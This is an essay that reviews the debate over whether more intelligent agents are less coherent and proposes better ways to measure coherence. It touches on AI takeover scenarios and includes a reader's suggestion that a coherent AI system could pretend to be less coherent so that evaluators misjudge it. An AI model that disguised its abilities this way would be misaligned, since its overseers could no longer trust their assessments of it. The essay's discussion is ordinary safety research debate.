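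Even if the ranking is right, an agent doesn't have to be more coherent than its rivals to defeat them. Gwern made this point by rewriting Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the viewpoint of an amoeba. People kill vast numbers of amoebas with soap and bleach, usually without noticing, although the rewritten argument implies that amoebas should have little to fear from people because people are less coherent. Gwern has also broken thermostats that behaved perfectly coherently. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, but its laws bind people who ranked above it.

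Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently:

effective capability = total capability × coherent fraction

Suppose one agent has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, while another has a capability of 100 and applies 50% of it coherently. Their effective capabilities are 9 and 50, so the less coherent agent is more than five times as effective. If an agent's capability rose tenfold, its coherent fraction would have to fall to less than a tenth of its earlier value before the agent became less effective.

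The survey can't show whether coherence falls that fast, because it produced only ranks. An entity in 40th place isn't twice as intelligent as one in 20th place, so nobody can multiply the two rankings. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that effective capability needs its own measurements. Gwern asked how anyone would know that existing estimates of an agent's power don't already account for its incoherence. For instance, a test of whether a model can finish a software project already includes the runs in which the model loses track of the task.

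Gwern also argued that as agents become more powerful, their accidents can become more serious even if accidents make up a smaller share of what they do. He compared this to an insurer that takes on 100 times as many independent contracts. The typical swing in its losses becomes ten times smaller as a percentage of the total, but ten times larger in money.

Several other readers wanted to drop the distinction between intelligence and coherence. One suggested replacing "intelligence" in the usual arguments about AI risk with "general competence", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. The reader thought the arguments would still hold, because developers train AI systems to get things done, and an incoherent system would struggle to compete in the market. Langosco preferred to ask how much influence a system has over its environment. People may be incoherent, but they build roads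 and helicopters, which would be very unlikely to appear by accident. He thought a system able to bring about such unlikely outcomes is dangerous whether or not its goals are simple or easy to understand.

Incoherence may even be a reasonable choice. Removing every conflict between its habits and aims would take an agent time and effort, and it may gain more by spending them on its work. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* therefore imagined a more intelligent but less coherent agent that permanently disempowers its rival. Another commenter agreed with most of the raters' judgements but still thought advanced AI extremely dangerous. This commenter, who had judged Google less coherent now than in its early days, proposed the term "relative coherence" for that sense of the word and "absolute coherence" for the ability to coordinate many things at once.

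These replies are convincing against the claim that incoherent AI is safe, but Sohl-Dickstein didn't make that claim. He thought incoherent systems would cause harm resembling industrial accidents or misinformation, and he said work on alignment was still important. He was arguing against the more specific scenario of a machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal at everyone's expense. Several readers thought a human level of coherence would be enough for that scenario, and one imagined giving Congress the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. The survey doesn't help settle how much coherence is needed, because it only ranked entities against each other.

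Sohl-Dickstein also found some comfort in the idea that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of an AI system's development, whereas a coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people. One reader replied that a clever, very coherent system could pretend to be less coherent. If so, a low coherence rating would be least trustworthy for the systems that people most need to judge.

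### A better study

Sohl-Dickstein listed several improvements himself. One was to replace the ranking of 60 entities with choices between two, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is more coherent. There are 1,770 possible pairs, but each rater could judge as few as they liked and stick to entities they know about. A zoologist could compare animals without having to rank a language model.

The answers would give each entity an Elo score, like those of chess players. If R is the score, then

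P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula used for language models' preferences, on a different scale. If two thirds of raters judge the ant more coherent than the ostrich, the ant's score should be about 120 points higher. Unlike a difference in ranks, a difference in Elo scores corresponds to a particular share of raters judging one agent more coherent than the other. But the zero point is arbitrary, so Elo scores still can't give the coherent fraction needed to calculate effective capability.

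Researchers can also use paired comparisons to estimate how often raters make mistakes. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) does this without knowing the right answers, by asking a language model about each pair twice with the order swapped. If a rater errs with probability e each time, and the errors are independent, the two answers conflict with probability 2e(1 − e). Conflicts on 18% of pairs would imply an error rate of 10%, assuming the rater is right more often than not. If the rater is more accurate in one order than the other, Li uses further repetitions to estimate the two error rates separately. The same approach could work with people if they had enough time to forget their first answers. It wouldn't catch a rater who consistently mistook simplicity for coherence, because that rater's answers would never conflict.

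To catch such mistakes, researchers would have to vary the definition. Sohl-Dickstein recommended this because the raters had probably interpreted his question in different ways, and a new wording that everyone understood the same way would still cover only one meaning. Researchers could randomly assign each rater one of the three parts of his question and compare the trends. Another group could rate how well they understand what each entity is trying to do. If the negative trend disappeared among entities that people understand equally well, that would suggest the original raters had been scoring their own understanding.

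Work on AI shows how much the definition of coherence can matter. In *Position* (2026), a language model scores the coherence of other models' answers from 0 to 100. An answer that isn't valid English gets 0, but a completely wrong answer can get 100 if it makes sense in context. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats coherence as evenness of ability across different areas of thinking. GPT-5 averages 58% across those areas, but scores 24% when the measure penalises unevenness.

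*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) measured how consistent people's and AI models' opinions about science were, based on how strongly they agreed with realist statements and with the opposing instrumentalist ones. (Roughly, realists think scientific theories describe the world as it is, while instrumentalists regard them as tools for prediction.) The score runs from 0%, for agreement spread at random, to 50%, for complete commitment to one side. The AI models scored 7.7 percentage points higher than physicists and 5.0 points higher than philosophers of science. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, AI models ranked as less coherent than living creatures of the same rated intelligence. The results are compatible, because a model can hold consistent opinions about physics and still lose track of a task. They show that whether machines count as more coherent than people depends on what the researcher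 asks.

Sohl-Dickstein also recommended recruiting a broader pool of raters, having more people choose the entities, and rating further attributes, such as trustworthiness and how much damage an entity can do. He advised researchers to preregister their hypotheses and statistical tests by publishing them before collecting answers. Otherwise, a researcher with several definitions, categories and ways of averaging could choose the combination that gave the clearest trend.

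He thought replacing opinions with objective measures would be better still. For intelligence, he suggested the computing power used to train a model, brain size relative to body size in animals, and IQ in people. For coherence in a machine learning model, he suggested testing how well its performance holds up after small changes to the task or to the random seed used in training. For animals and organisations, he proposed finding the resource that limits them most, such as food, time or money, and measuring how much of it they use on things that don't serve the animal's survival and reproduction or the organisation's mission.

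Suppose a charity's staff spend 60% of their time on its programmes, 25% on fundraising and 15% on disputes with each other. Its incoherence is 15% if fundraising serves the mission and 40% if it doesn't. Sohl-Dickstein questioned how to classify fundraising, as well as play and courtship displays in animals. He hoped that any real effect would be large enough to show up however such behaviour was classified, and wanted researchers to check whether it did.

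Another problem with this measure is that the agent's goal is still unknown. An organisation's real aims may differ from its stated mission, and a person who decides not to have children isn't incoherent for spending time on other things.
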